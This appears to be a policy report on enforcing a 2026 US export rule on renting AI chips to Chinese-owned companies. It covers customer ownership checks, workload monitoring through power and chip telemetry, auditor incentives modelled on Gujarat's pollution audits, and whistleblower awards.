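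BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that a diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Singapore was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, though it had earlier found no basis for prosecuting Alice Huang (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its chips (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026), but an inventory cannot show who has been using them.

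### The Blackwell chips in Jakarta

In the second case, journalists did identify the user. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, rented 2,304 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation that Introl summarises. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and the equipment arrived in October 2025. INF Tech said it used the chips for finance and drug discovery, did no military research and complied with American export controls.

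The rental was about seven times the threshold that BIS later set. Lawyers familiar with such deals said at the time that renting the chips did not break the export rules. A similar deal today would need one licence to ship the chips to Indonesia and another under the remote access provision.

| Conduct | Legal position when it happened | What is alleged or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech renting chips in Jakarta, from 2025 | The rental itself generally needed no licence | Whether a provider needed one if it bought chips specifically for a Chinese company |
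| Apex's agreements with Megaspeed, 2024 and 2025 | Renting computing generally needed no licence | Whether Megaspeed acquired chips on Alibaba's behalf, and who used them |
| Diversion of Megaspeed's chips to China | Unlawful without a licence, if it happened | US authorities are investigating, and the company denies breaking the rules |

Apex's deposits matter to the unsettled question in the second row. A deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 specified modules could mean that Megaspeed was buying them for Apex, which might have needed a licence under the 2023 controls on companies with Chinese parents. But a provider might ask for the same deposit to protect itself before spending billions on equipment for one tenant. An investigator would need to see the agreement, and perhaps the negotiations, to tell which.

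### Why a check at sign-up goes out of date

A KYC check describes the customer on the day of the check. Avellar and Grunewald consider enhanced checks useful for screening buyers before export but say these checks cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. A customer may later get a new owner, take on more chips or begin reselling. Apex's two largest deposits related to amendments to an existing agreement. If Megaspeed had examined Apex only when the two companies first signed, the check would have come before $3.64 billion in deposits.

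Providers could repeat the check every year and whenever a customer adds capacity, changes directors or pays from a new account. They would learn of changes that affect their own dealings with the customer, but they might see no sign of a share sale two levels up the ownership chain. Requiring the customer to report such a sale would again rely on the customer's honesty.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making know-your-customer (KYC) checks a legal requirement for American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and their foreign resellers, which would have had to run written customer identification programmes. They would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled those customers, and verify identities. Providers would have certified their programmes to the department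 each year and reported foreign customers' training of large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

Most of this came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Biden administration took comments until 29 April 2024 but left office without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office but left the 2021 order in place.

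The proposal would not have covered the Jakarta rental even if it had become law, because it applied to American cloud companies and firms reselling their services, and Indosat was an Indonesian company renting out its own hardware. The November 2026 rule applies to such companies through the chips they buy, but BIS has not given them a detailed list of identity records to collect like the one in the 2024 proposal.

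### The case that providers can do this

Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the rentals that matter most for the policy are large. The Jakarta equipment cost about $100 million. If a provider spent $50,000 investigating the customer for a deal that size, it would add 0.05 percent to the hardware cost. Few providers have thousands of Blackwell chips to spare, and few customers rent that many at once. BIS could therefore focus on a small number of contracts without examining small ones such as a university's $28,000 rental.

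Large deals also leave records with many companies. One Megaspeed entry describes a seven-year agreement with a Malaysian company, YTL DC South, for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity, which required a bank guarantee of $300 million. A bank asked to provide that guarantee would want to know where Megaspeed's income came from. Corporate records were enough for reporters to connect Apex to Speedmatrix. It is hard to hide a customer of this size from everyone involved, but the Megaspeed investigation shows that piecing together what they know can take a long time.

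Banks already do much of the work of identifying customers. Under a rule that took effect in 2018, American banks had to ask a new corporate customer to name anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it and one person who controlled it. Banks can also see payments that a data centre cannot. In the Janford case, prosecutors cited nearly $4 million in transfers from China. But when a Chinese parent openly funds its Singapore subsidiary, the payment is an ordinary transfer within a corporate group, and the bank is usually not allowed to tell the data centre about it.

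The banking rule was also designed to identify people, while the November rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If five people in Hangzhou each owned a fifth of a company, none would reach the 25 percent threshold, and the bank would have to name only the person in control. The bank could generally rely on the names the customer supplied unless it knew of a reason to doubt them.

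The evidence on such checks is discouraging. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify the real owner. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Warning them about the rules made little difference, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in many rich countries.

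The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that 52 percent of countries had the laws and structures needed to identify company owners, but only 9 percent met its standard for how well those laws and structures worked in practice.

The email experiment tested whether firms asked for identification, and the Task Force judged whole national systems. Neither measured how often a determined investigator finds a concealed owner, which would be the most useful number for estimating what an auditor could do. A cloud provider examining one $100 million customer can put far more effort into the check than a firm that sets up companies for a few hundred dollars each. But the provider would often begin with corporate documents that such a firm had prepared, and it would lose more money by turning the customer away. Researchers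 could repeat the email experiment with cloud resellers to learn how many ask who their customers are.

### What providers object to

The cost of checking ownership is a more convincing objection for small customers than for large ones. A provider with 10,000 customers cannot trace every customer's owners by hand, and most customers rent far too little to matter. Reserving full ownership checks for large rentals would be reasonable, but it is safe only if BIS does not add small Chinese customers together when it applies the threshold.

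Spending on checks can also grow without much visible result. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering controls recover about 0.1 percent of criminal proceeds and that complying with them costs businesses more than a hundred times the amount recovered. His calculation understates the value of the controls because it leaves out the crimes they deter. Cloud providers still have reason to worry about adopting a similar system.

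Providers also have to protect what they collect. Ownership checks can involve copies of passports and home addresses, and access logs show when and where particular employees work. In Europe, for instance, data protection laws may limit how long a provider can keep such records or restrict sending them to American officials. Storing only the result of a check would reduce the risk, but an investigator might later need the evidence behind it.

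Providers already appear to have lost business because of the rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion in AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December. The rule may have been meant to stop some of these deals, and delayed ones may still go ahead with a licence. Providers have a stronger complaint if lawful customers leave because the checks are slow or intrusive, or if a careful provider loses customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

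Resellers have a commercial reason to withhold customers' names from the data centre operator, which could offer those customers a lower price directly. An accredited auditor with a contractual right to see the reseller's files could help. The auditor would read the customer list, trace the owners of the large customers, and tell the operator only whether the total for companies covered by the rule exceeds the threshold.

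## Finding out what the computing is used for

A provider that has traced a large customer to its parent in Hangzhou may still not know whether the rental needs a licence, because the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems. BIS decides applications case by case, so it could license a rental only for drug discovery, and someone would then have to check that the customer kept to that use. Separate restrictions on support for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction can apply to rentals well below the threshold.

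The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by citing the "training or running" of advanced models, which could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Most technical research on monitoring chips tries to tell training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. That distinction matters for proposed international agreements on large training runs, but it does not settle whether a use qualifies for the recommender exemption, because companies both train and run recommender systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as models do more of their work after training.

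The available evidence ranges from public records to measurements taken inside the chip.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who controls it | Could an outside auditor trust it? | What it reveals about innocent customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public business records | What the company sells | Company registers, the press, the customer | Largely, since the auditor can look them up | Little that is not already public |
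| Bills and chip-hours | The most computing the customer could have done | Operator | More if bank payments match | Spending and size of projects |
| Power and network traffic | How hard the machines work, and in what pattern | Operator, unless the auditor installs a meter | Yes, if the auditor's meter is secure | Activity levels, and more with finer measurement |
| Scheduler logs | Which account ran which job, when and on how many chips | Operator or customer | Only with other records to compare | Project names and working patterns |
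| Workload classification | Whether activity looks like training, inference or something else | Whoever takes the readings | Only as far as the readings | The type of work, but not the code or data |
| Measurements signed by the chip | Readings that the operator's software cannot alter | Chip maker, through the design | Yes, if the hardware resists tampering | Depends on what the chip reports |

### Records of the customer and its jobs

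Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with company filings and other public information about its business. They propose this for chip exporters but note that cloud providers could do the same. A company with no app, shop or users would struggle to explain why it needs a thousand chips for recommendations. The check is much weaker for a company such as ByteDance, which has a plausible use for both recommender systems and language models.

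Bills show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but not how much the customer used them. An auditor might check usage in the logs of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines and records when each job starts and stops. In an IaaS rental, though, the customer often runs its own scheduler, so the operator may not have these logs. Even when the operator has them, the customer usually chose the job names, so a job called "video-ranking" could be training some other kind of model.

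A log for one account may also show only part of a project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, advises inspectors to assume that apparently separate cloud customers may be working for a single actor, which could divide a job among them. To check for this, an auditor would have to compare the logs of many customers, most of them innocent companies.

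### What a power meter can detect

An auditor can measure electricity at a cable, without relying on the operator's software. But total consumption is a poor guide to total computing, because the energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on how much undeclared work could fit within a plausible energy total:

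hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a customer declares 100 units of work, each of which could honestly take between 1 and 1.5 joules. The auditor has to accept a reading of 150 joules. If the customer does the work for 100 joules, it has 50 left over, and at half a joule per unit it can hide another 100 units. (The example ignores overhead, such as cooling. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the machine has free.)

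Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measured capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work can use a faster one. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times capacity. When the auditor could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the worst-case figure fell to 0.059 times capacity. But the auditor needs the customer's program and data to re-run the work, and power meters were attractive partly because they didn't require access to either.

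The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. When many chips train a large model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls accordingly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

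The researchers also tested disguises. The most effective one escaped a full day of monitoring in 13 percent of runs, but in small training experiments it required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging for an auditor, but the detection rates come from simulated power data, and the researchers had not checked their model of inference against real measurements. The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, including permitted training, so a data centre that lawfully trained recommender systems could set it off every day.

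### Recognising training at the chip

Measurements closer to the chip can distinguish more kinds of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished AI training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

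Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways and tested whether a classifier given examples of three disguises could detect the fourth. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the other only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the moment when training updates the model raised this lower rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The detection method needs physical access to the chips and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably continuous monitoring on site.

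Nvidia chips already report power use, temperature, memory use and several other readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Its classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

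The false positive rate was about 3 percent. If that rate applied to every half-minute of lawful work, each chip would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and 1,000 chips would cause about 88,000. A sensible provider would judge whole jobs instead of half-minutes, which would remove many of these alarms, but not those caused by a lawful program that looks like training throughout.

The reliability of these readings depends on who is checking whom. A provider that controls the host machine can use them to monitor a customer. But a customer that rents bare machines may control the operating system and could then interfere with the readings. Likewise, a provider's software can give an auditor false readings or replay old ones.

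Rahman and Tajdari say that reliably monitoring a suspect operator would require a protected path from the chip's sensors to the monitoring software, proof that nobody has replaced that software, and signed readings that nobody can reuse later. Some chips can already prove their identity with a built-in key, as location checks require, but a genuine chip can still pass on a false reading. According to Kimpson and colleagues, tamper-resistant reading paths and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

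A signed reading can prove that a chip drew 600 watts, but not what the calculation was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses watching for repeated changes to a model's weights in memory, which could distinguish training from other work and might be feasible within three years. It treats a calculation's number format as unreliable evidence because some companies train large models in low-precision formats usually associated with inference.

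### Comparing the work with the declaration

An auditor could also record the declared work and then watch for departures from it, much as MIRI has suggested. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe, one H200 and a small language model. He trained a detector only on the declared work, which was inference and idling, and it flagged anything sufficiently different.

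The detector had been given no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results depend on complete and honest recordings of declared work. If a customer runs prohibited work while the auditor is recording, the detector can learn to accept it and later raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings and later run known training to check that the alarm still works. Auditors should also record on several days, because in one check a detector trained on recordings from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days.

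A recommender system is a harder case because its declared work includes training. Kimpson found that when training made up 7 percent of the recordings used to build the detector, it flagged none of a separate full training run. The training in the recordings and the separate run used the same small model, so a detector built from recordings of recommender training might still flag the training of a language model. The exemption needs a test of this, which neither his experiment nor the classifiers for training and inference provide.

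Even a reliable alarm would mean only that the work was undeclared. The customer might have started a scientific simulation or updated its recommendation system. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

### A customer that declares a recommender system

Suppose a Shenzhen company that runs a shopping app rents 1,000 H100s in Johor for 90 days. The chips total about 15.8 million TPP, above the 12 million threshold, so the rental needs a licence unless the exemption applies. The company declares that it will use them to train the system that chooses which products its customers see.

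The bill will show 2.16 million chip-hours. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. At 4 percent, the total would be about the same as for GPT-3. Either total is enough to train a language model, so the bill is a reason to ask what the computing was used for, but it does not show whether a model was trained.

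Measuring how hard the chips worked would once have revealed more about what they were used for. Traditional recommender systems spend much of their time looking up information about users and products, which leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle. But *RankMixer* (2025), a paper on industrial recommender systems, reports that utilisation rose from 4.5 to 45 percent of peak after a redesign. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports 23.7 percent for training a short-video recommender, which it says significantly narrowed the gap with language models.

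Utilisation also varies with the size and setup of the job. In *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a version of RankMixer reached only 1.43 percent on six chips. A very low figure over the whole 90 days would make a large language-model run less likely, but a high one would be consistent with either use.

The provider might learn more from the scheduler log. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) contrasts a recommender job of 151.5 minutes with a language-model run of three weeks. According to the paper, recommender training also uses continuously updated data, while language-model training usually uses a fixed dataset. The provider would therefore have good reason to ask questions about a three-week job that runs on all 1,000 chips and takes in little new data.

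| Evidence | Would count against the declaration | Would fit both stories |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | The company has no product that makes recommendations | It has a shopping app and also develops language models |
| Bills | Little on their own | 2.16 million chip-hours |
| Utilisation | Little on its own | 25 to 45 percent of peak |
| Job lengths | One job on all the chips for three weeks | Many jobs lasting a few hours |
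| Incoming data | One large upload, then almost nothing | A steady stream |
| Power use | Long periods unlike the recorded sample | A regular rhythm about once a second |
| Code and data | A large general text collection and no product or user data | A language model adapted to shopping records |

Only the last entry in the middle column would come close to proof. The company might, for example, be testing a new recommender on a fixed set of old shopping records. A company that wanted to hide a language model could also split a long run into shorter jobs, since training programs routinely save their progress. Most of the useful signs can expose a customer that has not tried to look like a recommender company, but they are less reliable against one that has.

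Reading the code and data would be the strongest check but the most intrusive, because they may be the customer's most valuable secrets. Even then, the answer might depend on definitions. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) describes recommender systems that generate a sequence of suggestions, much as a language model generates text, and says the two fields are converging. If the Shenzhen company adapted a general language model to recommend products, an inspector who fully understood the system might still need BIS to decide whether the exemption covered it.

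### Rules that create evidence

BIS could use licences to make operators store evidence they would otherwise have no reason to keep, such as several years of bills, scheduler logs and chip readings. The operator or customer could still falsify these records, but would have to do so from the start and keep them all consistent. Giving BIS a false record is also a violation in itself, and may be easier to prove than the purpose of a training job run two years earlier.

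A licence could also give an auditor the right to install a power meter, witness recordings of the declared work and visit at short notice. The operator would need matching terms in its rental contract, since it cannot give the auditor access to software that only its customer controls. These rights would be most useful if everyone agreed to them before the chips arrived, because an operator under suspicion is unlikely to volunteer them.

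Because of the threshold, Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider separating the computing for restricted customers, which would also make all these measurements easier to interpret. If the Shenzhen company had its own hall, with its own power feed and network connection, a meter there would measure only that company and reveal nothing about its neighbours. But the operator could not easily lend spare chips to other customers and might have an empty hall when the lease ended.

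### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

In October 2024, BIS extended its scheme for pre-approved foreign companies to data centres, and it included many such duties in the new Data Center Validated End-User programme. Applicants had to describe their logging and monitoring, explain how much computing different uses would require, and list current and potential customers (Federal Register, 2024).

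Where appropriate, the half-yearly reports from approved operators had to cover how they used their computing power as well as their stock of chips, with a list of customers and a description of each one's use. Officials could review the records on site. BIS could also add conditions, such as a limit on the computing an operator provided to entities or countries of concern.

The customer-by-customer description of use is the most relevant of these duties to the recommender exemption. But the operator writes it and may know only what its customers have said. The standard report did not include an independent measurement of use. Operators had a strong reason to be careful, since BIS could suspend or revoke their approval. BIS expected the 2024 rule to result in only about ten applications, so it could have examined each operator closely.

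It is less clear what operators can rely on now. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the programme through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains that the rule split the programme in two. The November 2026 rule amends the part of the EAR that contains the programme, but BIS's summary does not mention the programme. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule suggests a return to the single programme of 2024, though the exact duties depend on the amended regulation.

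If the 2024 wording still applies, the November rule has widened the programme's potential use. Data centres were eligible in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5, so data centres in Malaysia would now be eligible. The 2024 terms also barred approved operators from using the chips for activities restricted under Part 744 of the EAR. BIS put its new control on remote access in that part, so an approved operator would presumably still need a further licence to serve large Chinese customers.

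### Confidentiality, cost and local law

Monitoring can expose more than its designers intend. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model weights. Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from chips' physical signals, and other work in which users' text was reconstructed from a model's internal routing. A probe that takes ten million readings a second therefore needs much stricter safeguards than a building meter that takes two. An auditor could reduce the risk by analysing the readings on site and sending BIS only the result.

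Cost varies just as widely. The chip's own readings cost almost nothing to collect, whereas Rahman and Tajdari report that a more detailed monitoring method made programs take roughly 13 to 54 times as long. One building meter is a modest expense for a large data centre, but 1,000 probes, with equipment to record and protect their output, would cost far more. Re-running declared work uses chips that the operator could otherwise rent out. It would make sense to start with the cheap measurements and use the expensive ones only when something did not fit the declaration.

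Some operators may be unable to agree to such monitoring. In its 2024 programme, BIS asked for customer lists only "absent a legal prohibition", since local law might forbid operators from disclosing them. BIS also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. Operators in Malaysia with investors from outside the United States might struggle to get such assurances, because the prime minister has objected to the new rule.

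## How private incentives work when violations are hard to see

An auditor able to trace a customer or monitor its chips may still have little reason to try hard. Under the export auditor proposal, the importer would choose and pay the firm that checks it, as companies do with their financial auditors. Importers prefer clean reports, so an auditor known for finding violations could lose business to a more lenient competitor. BIS could withdraw a dishonest auditor's accreditation only if it discovered the dishonesty.

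### What a missed violation costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor checks 20 data centres with about 7,000 chips each. Each centre pays it about $18,000 a year, which is roughly what Aarne and Grunewald's cost estimate implies for six visits. The auditor then finds a violation at one centre. If it reports the violation, it loses that client and perhaps four others that now see it as a risk, or $90,000 a year. If it stays silent and BIS finds out, it loses its accreditation and all $360,000 of its annual revenue from these clients. With these made-up numbers, the auditor expects to lose less money by staying silent if the chance of BIS finding out is below 25 percent.

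An auditor who ignores missing chips may be caught if the chips turn up in China with their serial numbers intact, the next inspector counts the servers properly, or a location check fails. Ignoring a hidden rental is much less likely to expose the auditor, because the chips stay in place and the contract may end before anyone else reads it.

An auditor that never looks for violations is even safer than one that finds a violation and conceals it, because concealment may leave behind notes or a resentful employee. If the auditor never traced the customer's owners, it has nothing to conceal, and BIS could not penalise it unless the approved plan required the search. Tracing owners also takes paid hours, so a competitor that skips it can charge less.

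Evidence from corporate fraud gives little support to the hope that concern for reputation will keep auditors honest, even large accounting firms, which could lose other business in a scandal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger part in detecting fraud than auditors, investors or the SEC did. Reputation generally seemed to be a weak incentive, except for journalists in large cases. The study covered only frauds that had come to light, so it could not count any that auditors had prevented.

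### Rewarding what BIS can measure

BIS could try to solve this by rewarding auditors for results, but it can measure some results far better than others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) analyses this problem. When a worker has several tasks, rewarding one also affects how the worker divides time among them all. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus.

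An export auditor with 40 staff hours for each data centre could spend them counting chips or tracing customers. If BIS recounted the chips at some sites and gave more audit work to the auditors whose counts were most accurate, every auditor would have a reason to move hours from tracing to counting. BIS would get accurate counts but might learn less about who was renting the chips than if it had offered no reward.

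Auditors rewarded for each violation they report could earn more by flagging every customer with a Chinese director, and BIS would then have to clear the lawful ones.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. BIS could pay one firm according to how accurately it counts chips, and pay another a fixed fee to examine contracts. The second firm would have no reason to neglect contracts in favour of counting, but a fixed fee would give it little reason to be thorough.

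Companies that check their customers also tend to start with what is easy to verify. In late 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia to confirm that they still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). This made sense at the time, since most rentals to Chinese companies needed no licence, but the same audit today would not reveal a breach of the November rule.

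### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors chosen and paid by their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire private environmental auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules' safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

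Even so, plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly $800, so many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit requirement. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

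- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

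Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

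The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the reform placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

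Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Plants had good reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of them in the year before the study.

### Which changes would work for remote access

Duflo and colleagues introduced their four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and without an adequate fee the auditor could not afford to do the work.

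BIS could copy two of the changes without knowing whether any particular audit was right, but the other two would require an independent way to check the audits.

| Change | Needs an independent way to learn the truth? | When counting chips | When looking for hidden customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | BIS could assign auditors | BIS could assign auditors |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | No | Importers could pay into the fund | The same, with a higher fee for reading contracts |
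| Repeat checks | Yes | Another inspector recounts and tests the chips | Another auditor may see the same misleading papers |
| Pay for accuracy | Yes | BIS compares the two counts | BIS can judge only cases where it learns the truth some other way |

Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove much of their reason to please importers. It would also remove importers' choice of auditor and most of the price competition that Aarne and Grunewald expect to produce cheaper methods. Auditors may still have little reason to search carefully.

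The engineering colleges could check a reading by putting their own instrument in the same chimney, but no instrument can measure who owns a cloud customer. BIS could send a second auditor to read the contracts, which would expose a first auditor who had skipped them. But the same convincing papers could mislead both auditors, and BIS would then record the first audit as accurate because the two agreed. If the first auditor found the hidden owner and the second did not, the first might lose pay because their findings differed.

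BIS could avoid part of this problem by testing auditors on cases where it already knew the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by the economist David Rahman in 2012, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. BIS might set up a company with a concealed Chinese parent, have it rent chips above the threshold and see whether the auditor found the connection. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for a week would cost about $380,000. Planting a set of documents with the operator's cooperation would cost much less.

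Such tests would show whether auditors were trying, and BIS could base their pay on the results. BIS would learn less about real violators, who might hide better than its test company did. An operator that knew about the test could also warn the auditor. For remote access, BIS would therefore have only an occasional substitute for the repeat measurements that the Gujarat reform relied on, which covered a fifth of all readings.

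### People who already know

Employees may know about a hidden rental without searching for it. A handful of people can smuggle a few hundred chips in a few days, but renting to a large customer for five years takes salespeople, engineers, support staff and someone to send the bills. Whistleblowers may therefore find remote use easier to detect than a missing chip.

The chance that someone reports a violation can rise sharply with the number of people who know about it. Suppose each person independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then about 4 percent if two people know and about 33 percent if 20 do. Colleagues who share a bonus or fear the same manager do not decide independently, so the true difference may be smaller.

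The SEC's whistleblower programme, the model for the proposed export awards, has uncovered violations that an outside visitor would have struggled to see. After the 2008 financial crisis, a unit of Merrill Lynch used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Grunewald recounts that insiders told the SEC, which settled for $415 million in 2016 and paid three of them a combined $83 million in 2018. He put the programme's total awards at more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025.

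Awards have varied a lot from year to year. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $60 million for 48 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) lists 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thought the agency was stingier than in earlier years.

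A whistleblower's chance of being paid is low. In 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It issued final denials to 275 people that year, and only about one in seven of those who got a final decision received an award. One whistleblower helped investigators understand complicated transactions and identify witnesses but received nothing at the time because the SEC had not collected any money from the violator.

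The SEC also has far more money from which to pay awards than BIS usually would. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion in 2026 (SEC 2026). Export penalties have totaled about $13 million in a typical year since 1996, and 30 percent of that is less than $4 million. A single large case could change this, since 30 percent of the Applied Materials settlement would have been about $76 million.

### Whether awards increase detection

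Large payments do not prove that a programme works, since some informants might have come forward anyway. Dyck and colleagues found that access to information and the prospect of money both significantly affected whether someone became a whistleblower. Data centre staff have access to the information, and an award would give them a financial reason to report it.

Awards might also discourage violations that nobody ever reports. Congress created the SEC programme for all listed American companies at once, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses state laws to form a comparison group. Some states already offered awards for reporting accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. The SEC programme should have made less difference to those companies than to companies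 facing such awards for the first time.

Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that a score estimating fraud risk from financial statements fell by up to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies once the programme took effect. Berger and Lee think managers probably tightened internal controls to correct problems before anyone reported them. The score measures warning signs rather than fraud itself, so companies might have improved it partly by making their accounts look cleaner.

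Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* found an even larger effect in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. He examined successful whistleblower lawsuits against healthcare providers that had overbilled, and estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred enough overbilling to save nearly $19 billion. Medicare records every claim it pays, so he could see providers' billing change. Nobody has a comparable record of who uses rented chips, so it would be hard to tell whether awards for reporting export violations were deterring prohibited rentals or just leading people to hide them better.

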